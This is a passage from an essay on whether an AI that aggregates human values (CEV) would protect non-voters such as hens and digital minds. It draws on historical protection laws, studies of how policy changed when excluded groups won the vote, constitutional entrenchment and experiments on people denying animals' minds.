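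The protection lasted and spread to other industries, despite some setbacks. An 1844 Act lowered the minimum age to eight but cut the youngest children's working day to about six and a half hours. Rising wages and new machinery, as well as the law, reduced child labour.

### Cattle, and the animals left out

Britain gave animals some legal protection before it had inspectors for children working in factories. Martin's Act of 1822, named after the Irish MP Richard Martin, made it a crime to beat or ill-treat cattle, horses, sheep and donkeys "wantonly and cruelly", with a maximum fine of £5. Martin brought some prosecutions himself, and in 1824 he helped found the society that became the RSPCA, which hired its own inspectors.

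The Act placed little burden on the legislators who passed it. Owners already had a financial reason not to injure their cattle, and most defendants were drovers, carters and market workers. Landowners could still hunt foxes. Parliament nevertheless extended the law to dogs and banned bull-baiting in 1835, and Britain has had a law against animal cruelty ever since.

A ban on wanton cruelty does much less for an animal whose suffering is profitable. The main federal animal welfare statute in the United States leaves out animals raised for food, and the Department of Agriculture doesn't apply the federal humane slaughter law to chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals killed for food there. Many states also exempt accepted or customary farming practices from their cruelty laws, so a farmer could keep a sow in a crate too small to turn around in if other farmers did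 the same, though someone who kept a dog that way might face prosecution.

These exemptions let the industry decide what counts as cruelty. Once enough farms adopt a practice, it becomes customary and the law stops applying to it. A rights floor would have the same defect if designers set the minimum at whatever farms normally provide, because no normal farm would fall below it.

### Proposition 12

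California's voters went further in 2018 by passing Proposition 12, a ballot measure on farm animals. Proposition 12 and a similar Massachusetts law, Question 3, require farms to give pigs, calves and hens room to turn around, lie down and extend their limbs, according to The New Lede's *Controversial Farm Bill measure targeting state animal laws heads to Senate showdown*. Both laws also cover products from other states. Proposition 12 won more than 7.5 million votes, or 63%, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*, and Question 3 won nearly 80% in 2016.

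Pork producers sued, arguing that California was regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four in 2023. According to KRCU's *MO Farmer Says 'Save Our Bacon Act' Threatens Emerging Pork Markets* (2026), opponents still say that farmers should not have to follow production standards set by another state. This is partly a complaint about being governed without a say, since a pig farmer in Iowa has no vote in California. But the farmer, unlike the pig, has a choice, because he can sell his pork elsewhere.

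The cost to consumers is in dispute. Straight Arrow News, in *The $30M fight over pigs, pork and state power* (2026), reports that the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby group, cites a study that found prices for the covered products rose nearly 20% in California. Critics call this overstated and cite government figures showing that about 27% of producers already comply without major disruption. But producers can comply and still charge more, so those figures don't settle the dispute.

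Some farmers now want to keep the law because they profit from it. Russ Kremer, who manages a network of Missouri pig farmers, told KRCU that the share of qualifying farms had risen from 8% or 9% to 40%. He has a stake in the law, and his figure is well above the government's. Joe Maxwell, another Missouri farmer, gets about 5% more for pigs he sells in California, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). A group of Democratic senators has also argued that overturning the law would hurt farmers who spent money to meet its standards.

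Congress may still overturn it. In April 2026, the House passed a farm bill, 224 to 200, that would stop states from imposing their housing standards on animals raised elsewhere. The bill would give producers "a federal right to raise and market their covered livestock". The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version in September without that provision, but senators could still add it on the floor, according to *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (Vet Times, 2026).

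Neither bill had become law by 30 November. According to Moynihan (2026), *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, Republicans had less than three weeks to deliver the bill that President Trump wanted. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January 2027. The override needs 60 votes in the Senate. The committee's Republican chairman dislikes Proposition 12 but has said he doubts that any Democrat would vote for the override. For now, how much space the pigs have depends on a divided Senate and on farmers who have already paid for bigger pens.

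Even veterinary professionals disagree about what pigs need. The American Veterinary Medical Association strongly supports the override and says Proposition 12's requirements are "not scientifically based". More than 700 veterinary professionals signed a letter asking Congress to reject the override. A designer who appointed a vet as the pigs' proxy could get either answer, depending on the vet.

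### Protectors in Queensland

Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the parliamentary campaign against slavery, chaired a committee in the 1830s that recommended official protectors for Aboriginal people in Australia. Colonial and state governments later passed the best-known protection laws. Queensland's Act of 1897 followed reports of violence, opium addiction and forced labour, and some of its supporters wanted to stop these abuses.

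The Act let the government move Aboriginal people to reserves and keep them there. Employers needed a protector's permission to hire them. From 1901, protectors could collect workers' wages and hold them in accounts, and workers needed permission to spend their own money. Officials also used the reserve system to separate children from their families. Local protectors were usually police officers, often from the same force that had taken part in frontier violence.

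Most Aboriginal people in Queensland could not vote in state elections until 1965, and some controls on their wages continued into the 1970s. In 2019, the state agreed to pay A$190 million to settle a class action over wages that workers had never received.

The government enforced this law for generations, partly because it gave employers cheap workers and gave the state control over the workers' savings. The people it covered could describe exactly what was wrong and often protested, but they could not dismiss their protectors. Good intentions at the start did not help them much. Under a rule like Cederborg's, which admits wishes that show concern for a person, some of the protectors' wishes might have passed as concern. His alternative test, whether the person would approve, would have given a better result, as long as the protector did not answer for them.

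### What made protection work

Whether a protection worked seems to depend more on who bore the loss than on how much money was involved. Abolition succeeded despite its enormous cost, but most British voters lost little from it or from factory reform, and the government compensated the slave owners. By contrast, almost every American voter eats animal products, and the farms have a well-funded lobby.

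Protection also worked better when the enforcer gained nothing from the abuse. Factory inspectors achieved more than the local magistrates before them. In contrast, planters' assemblies refused to restrain planters, and Queensland's protectors worked for a government that benefited from the protectors' power. An independent AI could be a good enforcer in this respect, provided its objective did not reward it for saving money in ways that harmed the hens.

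Groups without a vote also benefited when people with political influence had their own reasons to support a protection. Mill workers wanted shorter days, and some pig farmers want to keep their Californian customers. Such allies may stop supporting the protection when their interests change, so a designer should prefer a welfare term or a floor that holds without them.

Finally, most of the human groups could act for themselves. Enslaved people rebelled, and former child workers told a parliamentary committee in 1832 about beatings and exhausting hours. Hens can do neither, so the animal laws are their closest precedents. Those laws have stopped some gratuitous cruelty but have done much less about profitable farming practices, though Proposition 12 is a partial exception.

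Five well-known cases are weak evidence for any of this. They all come from Britain, its former colonies or the United States, and British reformers influenced several of them. Anyone who already knows how each case ended can find a pattern that fits. Studying only famous laws also makes the record look better than it was, because it leaves out groups that no legislature ever tried to protect. A fairer test would collect every protective bill, including failures such as the British bills against bull-baiting in 1800 and 1802, before looking at who bore the burden and who handled enforcement.

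Mill workers and the descendants of enslaved people eventually won the vote, so later protections for them no longer depended only on other people's goodwill. Of these groups, only animals have had two centuries of legal protection without a vote.

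## What changed when excluded groups gained the vote

If other people already protect a group's interests, giving its members the vote should change little. If James Mill was right about women, for example, governments should have acted much the same after women gained the vote. Economists can check such claims because states and towns extended the vote at different times.

A change in policy after an excluded group gained the vote would show that policy depended on who could vote. It wouldn't prove that the old policy was unfair, since new voters may use their power to take more than their share. If policy doesn't change, the group may already have been well protected, but it may also have wanted the same things as everyone else or had too few votes to affect policy.

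### Comparing places that changed with places that didn't

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose 1,000 children die each year in each of two states. One state gives women the vote, and a few years later deaths there have fallen to 850. In the other state, where women still can't vote, deaths have fallen to 920. Something common to both states, such as cleaner water, presumably explains 80 of the 150 deaths avoided in the first. Researchers using this method attribute the other 70 to the vote.

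This comparison works only if both states would have followed the same path without the reform. A state that gave women the vote early might already have been spending more on children. The campaign for the vote could also have had its own effects. The historian Annelise Orleck told The Dartmouth (2018), a student newspaper, that middle-class and working-class women who came together around the suffrage movement also pushed to get poor children out of work and into school.

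Politicians also help decide who votes, and they may admit a group only where they expect its support. Vernby (2013), in *Inclusion and Public Policy*, argues from standard models of political competition that selection bias is inherent in estimating how non-citizen voting affects policy. Comparing countries is also difficult. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, calls the evidence on voting and redistribution "mixed and puzzling", because some researchers find that democracy raises government spending while others find that democracies and autocracies make much the same policies. The better studies examine reforms within a single country, where local politicians didn't fully control the timing.

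### American women and child deaths

By 1920, when the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote across the United States, 29 of the 48 states had already let women vote in at least some elections. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) compared the dates of these laws with changes in deaths and public spending. It found that child mortality fell by 8–15% after women gained the vote, or about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationwide. Public health spending rose suddenly and paid for door-to-door campaigns that taught families about hygiene.

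The diseases involved fit this explanation. Miller estimated that deaths from meningitis fell by 23%, deaths from diphtheria by 24% and deaths from diarrhoea among children under two by 11%, though the last two estimates are statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Doctors had no antibiotics yet, so boiling milk and washing hands were among the best defences.

Deaths didn't fall among babies under one or among adults. Miller thinks the campaigns did little for newborns because they couldn't make childbirth safer. The lack of change among adults counts against rival explanations such as general prosperity, which should have helped everyone. It also means that women's votes at first lengthened children's lives but not women's own.

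Miller's checks on the timing are reassuring. Child deaths didn't rise or fall unusually just before the laws passed. The effect was also similar in states that chose women's suffrage and in states where the Amendment imposed it. Local enthusiasm can't explain when women got the vote in the second group.

The estimates still have weak points. Only ten states kept adequate death records in 1900, and not all 48 did until 1933. Nobody counted each state's children every year, so Miller had to use numbers of deaths rather than death rates. Miller adjusted for each state's steady trend, but this adjustment would miss a sudden change in the number of children.

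Econometricians have since identified another problem with studying reforms that spread gradually. After 1920 every state had women voters, so the method partly compares late adopters with early ones. If the effect grows over time, the early states are still improving, which makes the late states' gains look too small. Miller found little sign that the effect on younger children changed over the years, so the problem may be minor for deaths. It could matter more for spending, because according to Fujiwara, Miller found that health-related spending rose by 36% in the year after women gained the vote and by 81% after five years.

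Politicians seem to have acted largely out of fear of losing votes. In 1921, Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which paid for health work with mothers and children. Miller quotes a historian who thought Congress acted mainly from "fear of being punished at the polls", when nobody yet knew how women would vote. Women turned out not to vote as a bloc, and Congress let the funding lapse in 1929. Morgan-Collins (2018) also notes that opponents later undid some of the early gains from women's suffrage. A group can therefore keep its votes and still lose a protection if politicians stop believing that those votes depend on it.

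### Groups that gained from their own votes

The children in Miller's study never voted, so their survival shows what happens when people who care about a non-voter gain influence. Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues have some evidence that women eventually benefited from their own votes. In 1937, the first antibiotics, sulfa drugs, arrived in the United States and made infections after childbirth treatable. Maternal deaths then fell more in states that had given women the vote before 1920. Women could vote in every state by 1937, so the study compares longer and shorter experience of voting, and states that acted early may have differed in other ways too.

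The Voting Rights Act of 1965 provides more direct evidence. It removed the literacy tests that seven of the eleven southern states had used to keep Black citizens from registering. Fewer than 8% of Black residents in Mississippi were registered to vote just before the Act, according to *Valuing the Vote* (2012), a National Bureau of Economic Research digest. By 1967, Black registration was above 50% in every southern state.

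In *Valuing the Vote*, the study behind the digest, Cascio and Washington (2012) asked whether state aid shifted toward places where more people had gained the vote. They compared changes in aid over 20 years between counties with large Black populations and mostly white counties, and between states that lost their literacy tests and southern states that never had one. Suppose, with invented figures, that in a state that lost its test, aid per resident rises by $50 in a county with a large Black population and by $30 in a mostly white county, a gap of $20. In a southern state that never had a test, the same two kinds of county gain $35 and $30, a gap of $5. The $15 difference between the gaps is the estimated effect of ending the test.

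Cascio and Washington found that turnout and state transfers both grew more in counties with larger Black populations where literacy tests had ended. A 10% rise in turnout went with a rise of about 10% in transfers. This figure is approximate, partly because they had to use presidential turnout as the closest available measure of who had gained a vote. Other changes of the 1960s, such as school desegregation, could also distort the result if they affected these counties differently in states with and without tests. Local officials could also still have spent the money their counties received mainly on white residents.

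In Brazil, poorer people could already vote, but their ballots were often invalid. About 23% of adults couldn't read or write a simple note, and the paper ballot required voters to write down a candidate's name or number. In São Paulo in 1998, voters had to choose from 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. New electronic machines let voters type a number and check the candidate's photograph, and warned them if the number matched no candidate. The machines increased the number of valid votes, but this was largely unintended, since the government mainly wanted faster counting.

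Voting machines were scarce in 1998, so in most states only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters used them. Everyone used them in 2002. In a state where 80% of voters lived in municipalities above the cutoff, 80% of the state's voters switched in 1998 and the other 20% in 2002. Where most voters lived in smaller municipalities, most switched in 2002. Fujiwara found that health's share of spending followed this pattern, growing faster first in the states where more voters switched in 1998 and then in the others. Another cause could explain this only if its effect also shifted from the first group of states to the second at the same election.

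| Effect of switching a whole state from paper to machines | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Valid votes, as a share of turnout | +10.2 points | 1.7 |
| Health care's share of state spending | +3.4 points | 0.8 |
| Less-educated mothers with at least seven prenatal visits | +6.9 points | 4.0 |
| Underweight babies among births to these mothers | −0.53 points | 0.25 |

As a rough guide, chance alone seldom produces an estimate more than twice its standard error. The estimates for votes and health spending are well above that threshold, the one for birthweight is just above it, and the one for prenatal visits is not above it. Better-educated mothers, who could already use a paper ballot, saw almost no change in their babies' health, which supports the link with voting.

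Total state spending showed no clear change. The extra money for health came mostly from administration and planning, and Fujiwara warns that losses in areas he couldn't observe may have offset some of the gain. *Free or fair elections?* points out that the machines also stopped officials from adding false votes during the count, but gave people more reason to vote twice. Politicians may therefore have responded partly to a more honest count. Fujiwara looked for signs that fraud explained the extra votes and found little.

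Sweden's parliament voted unanimously in 1975 to let non-citizens vote in municipal elections after three years' residence. The law applied everywhere at once, but newly eligible non-citizens made up less than 1% of the electorate in some municipalities and almost 15% in others. Vernby compared municipalities and found that spending on education and on social and family services rose substantially where non-citizens made up more than a negligible share of the electorate.

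Iturbe-Ormaetxe, Sánchez-Pagés and Solano-García (2023), in *The redistributive effects of enfranchising non-citizens*, studied the same reform and found a large effect in some places and none in most. They divided the municipalities into 56 where the previous election had been close enough for the foreign voters to overturn and 220 where it hadn't. In Ale, for example, the left had won by 2.2 points and foreigners now made up 6.5% of voters. In Arvidsjaur, the left had won by almost 36 points and the foreign share was 0.3%.

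In the close municipalities, each extra percentage point of foreign voters was associated with a local tax rise of 0.06 to 0.08 points, with a standard error of about 0.02. In the others, the estimates were near zero. Taxes probably rose because the parties offered services that the new voters wanted. Poorer voters electing the left to tax the rich doesn't fully explain the rise, because foreigners earned nearly as much as Swedes and the left's share of the vote fell slightly. A weaker version of the same pattern may have begun the year before the reform, so these results call for some caution.

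In the 220 municipalities where giving foreigners the vote didn't affect taxes, their votes couldn't change who won, so politicians had little reason to compete for them. The lack of an effect there isn't evidence that foreigners were already well protected.

### White and Black schools in the South

Black and white children in the segregated South allow an unusually clear comparison. No children could vote, but after 1920 white women could, while poll taxes, literacy tests and intimidation kept most Black women and men from voting. If white women voters had cared about all children equally, Black and white schools should both have gained.

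In a 2015 study of southern school spending, Celeste Carruthers and Marianne Wanamaker credited the Nineteenth Amendment with up to a third of the rise in public school spending between 1920 and 1940. White schools gained far more than Black schools, so women's suffrage widened the gap between them. Voters cared about children who couldn't vote, but they put their own community's children first, and officials could neglect the others without losing an election.

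Black children did benefit in some ways. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) estimate that a Black child who lived under women's suffrage from birth to age 15 got about one more year of schooling, compared with an average of 5.2 years before. This is compatible with the spending results, because a group can gain and still fall further behind. The Dartmouth reports that later earnings rose by 34% for southern white children, but the researchers found no clear rise for southern Black children.

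### What carries over to extrapolated voters

Real voters are often ignorant, busy and selfish, and CEV should correct for at least the first two. Perhaps men in 1910 opposed spending on hygiene because they didn't know that boiling milk saved lives. If so, an AI that extrapolated only those men's wishes would have paid for the hygiene campaigns without counting any women's wishes.

Ignorance probably explains only part of what happened. Legislators increased health spending almost as soon as women could vote, too soon for them to have learned much new about germs. The difference was that they now needed women's support. Most male voters also had children. If fathers' love for their children did not produce these campaigns until women voted, voters' milder concern for hens is weak protection for hens, unless extrapolation greatly strengthens that concern.

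How much extrapolation would help depends on why voters neglected the group. More facts would correct a mistake about milk. But the Southern officials who turned Black citizens away at registration didn't lack facts, and an AI would have to rely on such people wanting, on reflection, to lose their hostility, as Fred hoped to do in Yudkowsky's example. Someone who merely prefers lower taxes to better schools for other people's children might see no reason to change. The studies can't separate these reasons for neglect, and nobody can run the same test on extrapolated voters. The studies therefore give no estimate of how CEV would treat a non-voter, but they are a reason to ask for more than an assurance that the voters will be kind.

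The Swedish result carries over more directly, because it depends on arithmetic as well as on human failings. When only humans vote on the farm with 100 voters and 200 hens, intensive farming wins by 120 units. If each hen's vote added 0.5 units for roomy farming, the hens would add 100 units, too few to change the outcome, much as in Arvidsjaur. An AI choosing among many barn sizes might still pick a slightly roomier one. In a bargaining parliament, even a delegate with little influence has something to trade.

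Low turnout matters less when an AI aggregates values than it does in an election. Only 30% of Sweden's eligible foreign residents voted in the 2022 local elections, according to Radio Sweden's *Eligible but absent*, whereas an AI would count people's extrapolated wishes whether or not they took part. But the AI could still misread a wish, and that vote would be lost like a spoilt ballot. Brazil's voting machines reduced spoilt ballots by letting voters check their choice before confirming it. A human could check the AI's account of her wishes in a similar way, but a hen could not, so she might be given a vote and gain nothing from it.

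The gains that groups made through their own votes are therefore a poor guide for animals. Hens can't vote or put electoral pressure on legislators. Their position is closer to that of the children Miller studied, who benefited when more of the people who cared about them could vote. But CEV already counts every living human, so there is no excluded group of people who care about hens to add. Hens would need the people already counted to care more about them, or a proxy or welfare term that benefits them as women's votes benefited children.

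Even the comparison with children is probably too hopeful, because children have connections to the electorate that hens lack. Every voter was once a child, and most have children in the family. Children also grow up and vote, so a politician who neglects them may have to answer for it later.

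## Whether the split is stable or self-serving

Children need protection without a vote for about eighteen years, until they can vote for themselves, but hens would need it for as long as there are hens. A split between voters and protected non-voters could fail in three ways: voters might reject the protection on reflection, somebody might change the rule, or the population might change until the split no longer fits it.

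### Whether voters would keep a protection they did not choose

Suppose designers give the 200 hens on the farm a floor of zero, which rules out intensive farming (A) and leaves the 100 voters with roomy farming (B). Later the AI works out whether the voters' extrapolated volitions favour keeping the floor, which means comparing A and B again. If extrapolation hasn't changed how many people care, A wins by 120 units as before, and the floor goes. If at least 26 voters have come to care as much as the ten hen lovers do, B wins and the floor stays. So in this simple case, the voters keep the floor only when they would choose B without it, which means the hens no longer need it.

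The cost of changing back could make the floor last longer. Once farmers have built roomy barns, the voters would keep the barns if putting the cages back cost each voter more than 1.2 units. Some pig farmers defend Proposition 12 for a similar reason. But the cages would become attractive again when the barns wore out and needed replacing.

CEV's rule of acting only where people agree, without strong opposition, could protect the floor for much longer. The ten hen lovers strongly oppose removing a floor that is already in place, so the AI might leave it alone. But if there is no floor, the other ninety may oppose adding one, and the AI might leave the cages alone. The designers' initial choice could therefore survive without most voters agreeing to it. A supporter of CEV could fairly complain that this gives designers the kind of influence CEV was meant to remove.

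Living under a protection can also change people's minds. People in Britain today inherited its ban on slavery, and hardly any of them want to repeal it. An extrapolation could include this effect by modelling what voters would think after fifty years without caged hens. But it could also model fifty years with caged hens, and the designers would have to justify their choice.

### Who may change a floor or a weight

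Constitutions sometimes entrench a rule, making it harder to amend than ordinary law or impossible to amend at all. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, forbids any amendment that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic, social and federal state.

The Basic Law also protects future generations and animals, but less strongly. Article 20a, added in 1994, requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, mindful of its responsibility to future generations. An amendment in 2002 added animals. Article 79(3) doesn't list Article 20a, so a two-thirds majority in both houses could repeal it. Article 20a has still had some effect. In 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down rules allowing small-group cages for laying hens because the government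 had not properly consulted its animal welfare commission.

Entrenching a rule is harmful when the rule is a mistake. Article 79(3) also protects the division of Germany into states. Even if nearly every German came to prefer a single central government, parliament couldn't amend the Basic Law to create one. Germans could try to replace the whole constitution, but people might have no way to replace an objective that an AI had locked in. On Arbital, Yudkowsky asks people who want to program in liberal democratic values whether they would like to be "stuck with your off-the-cuff definition a million years later", and the same question applies to programming in a weight of 0.2 for hens.

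A designer can compare the loss from entrenching a mistake with the loss from leaving a good protection open to repeal. Suppose that, if hens can feel, a unit of their welfare deserves a weight of 0.5. Repealing the floor would then take 800 × 0.5 = 400 weighted units from the hens and save the voters 200, for a net loss of 200 a year. If hens feel nothing, keeping the floor wastes 200 a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that hens feel nothing, and that voters would repeal the floor in that case if they could. There is a further 30% chance that hens do feel and voters would repeal it anyway.

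| | Expected yearly loss if the floor is entrenched | Expected yearly loss if voters can repeal it |
|---|---|---|
| Hens, 10% chance that they feel nothing | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 200 = 54 |
| An insect species, 60% chance, same stakes | 0.6 × 200 = 120 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 200 = 24 |

With these invented figures, the designer should entrench the floor for hens and leave the floor for insects open to repeal. The case for entrenchment is stronger if voters get many chances to repeal a floor. A floor with a 10% chance of repeal in each generation has about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations, though later voters might restore it.

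Designers could also entrench the method for updating a weight instead of the weight itself. In an example on Arbital, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree on how to measure it, especially before either knows the answer. Under an entrenched method, new research on pain could lower the weight given to a hen, but a rise in the price of eggs could not. The method itself might be wrong, so someone would still need the power to correct it.

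Anyone with that power will be tempted to use it on results they dislike. In Yudkowsky's example, ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the outcome before running it, and are horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they can edit the result, they will put the battles back, but if they refuse to look, they may miss a programming error that destroys them. He suggests letting one person inspect the outcome and tell the machine only to proceed or stop, with no other information reaching the programmers. A reviewer with the same limited power over the hens' floor could halt an AI that was misapplying it, but couldn't lower it to make eggs cheaper.

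Voters may be able to evade the floor without amending it. If it names hens, breeders could produce a bird that isn't legally a hen. A floor that covers any animal likely to suffer would be harder to evade, but it would require more judgment from the AI.

### When non-voters could vote, and voters make new non-voters

Moret mentions philosophers who argue for raising animals' cognitive abilities to about the level of most humans, partly for democratic reasons. If an AI did this for the 200 hens, they could say how they wanted to be governed, and it would be hard to keep denying them votes. The hens should keep their floor, since human voters could have one too, but the AI would have to remove or reduce their welfare term to avoid counting the same welfare twice.

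The existing voters would have a strong reason to prevent this. On the farm, admitting the hens would turn a 120-unit win for intensive farming into a large defeat, and the 100 humans would also have to share votes on other subjects with 200 new voters. They could refuse to pay for the enhancement, or raise the standard for voting once the hens had met it.

Politicians face similar incentives when they decide whom to admit. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, notes that American parties' positions on statehood for Washington, D.C., match their political interests, as their positions on Alaska and Hawaii once did. He warns that an AI's designers could give standing only to their allies, and that people could try to influence which new holders of values come into existence.

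Digital minds are especially easy to exclude because their creators control what they can do. Suppose the rule gives a vote to any digital mind that can reason about fair terms of cooperation. A company could build workers that feel pain but can't reason in this way, so they would never qualify. If keeping each worker above its floor takes 1 unit a year from the voters, repealing the floor would save the voters 10 units a year with 10 workers and 10,000 units with 10,000 workers. The voters would have more reason to repeal the floor as the number of workers grew, and the workers would still have no influence over the decision.

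Baum also suggests that artificial minds might be so vulnerable to hacking that designers should deny them standing, since a single attack could change the values of many copies. This is a real danger, but the people who benefit from excluding these minds may also be able to fix their security. A rule that excludes a being because of a defect should therefore require the being's makers to repair the defect if they can. Designers could also write the test for admission before anyone knows which minds will pass, and have the AI apply it without asking the current voters each time.

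### What "self-serving" means

A line between voters and non-voters is self-serving if the people who drew it did so because it benefits them. Humans do benefit from leaving hens out, but that alone doesn't show why they did it, because someone with no interest in cheap eggs might draw the same line. A better test is whether the people who drew the line would keep it if it started to work against them.

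Whether the line is justified doesn't depend on why people drew it. Suppose doctors campaign for a law that lets only doctors perform surgery, because they want to keep their fees high. Their motive is self-serving, but the law is still good. People can also draw a bad line sincerely, as some supporters of Queensland's protection law probably did.

Motives matter most when the evidence allows a wide range of answers. For example, a designer who likes cheap eggs could pick a low weight for chickens from the range of published estimates. Baum calls this choosing "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". Such a motive wouldn't prove the weight wrong, but it would be a good reason to ask someone without the motive to check it.

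### Experiments on denying animals' minds

Psychologists have tested whether wanting to eat animals leads people to play down the animals' minds. *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants ate dried beef or dried nuts and then answered questions about animals. Those who had eaten beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and gave a cow lower moral status. Eating beef also reduced the extent to which they thought a cow had the mental states needed to suffer, but only indirectly.

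Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three further studies with Australian students. In the first, 63 meat eaters rated 32 animals on ten mental capacities, such as pain, fear and planning, and said how willing they would be to eat each one. The animals they were more willing to eat tended to get lower ratings for mental capacity. This could mean that people deny minds to the animals they eat, or that they avoid eating animals with obvious minds.

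In the second study, sixty-six meat eaters read about a cow and a sheep, both pictured in a field. They learned that one would move to other paddocks and eat grass, while the other would go to an abattoir and be sold as meat in supermarkets. They rated the animal bound for slaughter slightly lower for mind.

In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated both studies with 959 American meat eaters after publishing their plan.

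| | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an animal's perceived mind and its edibility | −0.42 | −0.45 |
| Correlation between its perceived mind and how wrong it seems to eat it | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Average mind rating (1 to 7), animal sent to graze | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Average mind rating (1 to 7), animal sent to slaughter | 4.08 | 4.66 |

The replication makes it much less likely that these results were flukes, but doesn't show why they occur. In both versions of the second study, participants rated the grazing animal first, so some of the drop could come from rating a second animal. The correlations in the table also compare animals with one another. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people instead, those who saw more mind in animals were hardly less willing to eat them, with a correlation of −0.06.

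The third study by Bastian and colleagues tests the motive more directly. Participants rated the mind of a cow or a sheep, and later wrote an essay on how meat gets from the farm to the supermarket, with roast meat and apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards and others an apple. Before tasting anything, they rated the other animal. Among the 120 participants, ratings fell from 4.31 to 4.03 in the meat group but barely changed in the apple group, from 4.40 to 4.38. Both groups had written about the same subject, so the difference seems to come from expecting to eat meat. The steady ratings in the apple group also suggest that rating a second animal doesn't lower ratings much by itself. Participants whose ratings fell further felt slightly less bad, as we would expect if denying the animal's mind eased their discomfort. This study is the best evidence about motive,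 but it is also the least tested, because Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat it.

Other findings are mixed. Tan, Bastian and Smillie, in *Meating of the Minds*, found in groups of 355 and 251 people that those more committed to eating meat denied animals' minds more strongly when reminded of the animals' suffering. But Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, told people about an animal in a distant country and found that calling it food lowered its perceived capacity to suffer. Saying that it had been killed, or that humans were responsible, had no such effect. The participants presumably didn't expect to eat the animal, so the effect of the word "food" may come partly from habit.

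Ioannidou, in *Minding some animals but not others*, found that vegetarians' and pescatarians' moral views of animals also shifted to suit their diets, even between animals of the same species, such as dairy cows and beef cows. Jacobs and colleagues add that people who avoid meat may have a motive to see more mind in food animals.

The measured effects are small, between 0.15 and 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Such a bias would matter most when a designer's estimate was close to the point where two options tie. For example, if an unbiased estimate of a hen's weight was 0.26, a bias that lowered it by 5% would bring it to 0.247 and switch the decision back to intensive farming.

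These results are partly reassuring for CEV, because extrapolation is supposed to correct false beliefs about minds, and someone who had stopped wanting meat would have no reason to keep those beliefs. But the near-zero correlation across people suggests that recognising an animal's mind may not be enough to change how someone treats it.

### If a more capable species drew the line

Suppose a species far more capable than humans runs the Earth. It feeds us, treats our illnesses and forbids cruelty to us, but its AI combines only that species' wishes. We saw earlier that such a species might owe us nothing under a theory based on bargaining, but here it protects us anyway. We can therefore ask which of its reasons for denying us a vote we could accept if they were true of us.

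The reasons for leaving out hens are unconvincing when we imagine another species using them to leave us out. That species might say that its members' extrapolated volitions will give us votes if we ought to have them. We would probably find this worrying, since nobody could promise us that result and we would have no say in correcting a mistake. Nor would we be satisfied to hear that one vote for each member of its own species makes a simple rule.

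Doubt about whether we can feel would be a better reason. If our feelings seemed faint or uncertain to the species, it could honestly give our welfare less weight. We could accept some reduction, but hardly a weight of zero while the doubt remained. The species might also object that 8 billion humans would outvote its million members on everything. We might then accept a limit on our combined share of the votes, or firm protections for the minority, but neither would require denying us votes entirely.

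Incapacity is the reason for exclusion that holds up best when the roles are reversed. Some decisions might involve ideas that no human could grasp even after years of explanation, and for those we could reasonably accept a trustee, much as a patient lets a surgeon choose the technique. But we can form views about where we live, whether to have children and which treatments to refuse, so incapacity wouldn't justify excluding us from those decisions. A hen can form views on almost nothing a government decides, so the same reason would justify excluding her from far more decisions, though not a digital mind like Emma.

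The reversal can mislead us if we imagine hens with human interests. Many people would hate to live under benevolent rulers, however well fed, because they value governing themselves, but nobody has shown that hens do. If we take a hen's place, we should take on her interests too, and then space, pain and fear of foxes probably matter more than a vote. The exercise supports guaranteeing hens protection more strongly than it supports giving them votes.

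### The case for those who draw the line

Somebody has to choose the first voters, so the fact that humans chose humans doesn't prove bias. Under CEV, a programmer who could have aimed the AI at her own wishes gets one vote among billions, the same as a farmer who has never heard of the project, and it would be odd to call that selfish. But a person can be generous towards other humans and still favour humans over everyone else, and giving humans equal votes doesn't rule out that bias in CEV's designers.

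Wider membership can also serve its designers. Someone who loves animals may support Moret's proposal because she expects trillions of animals to vote for what she already wants. A company that sells digital minds may have a commercial reason to support giving them a vote. These proposals might still be right, as a humans-only base might be, and we have to judge each by its reasons. But we can put the same test to the animal lover as to everyone else by asking whether she would still want hens to vote if their extrapolated values included something she hated, such as a world with no wild foxes.
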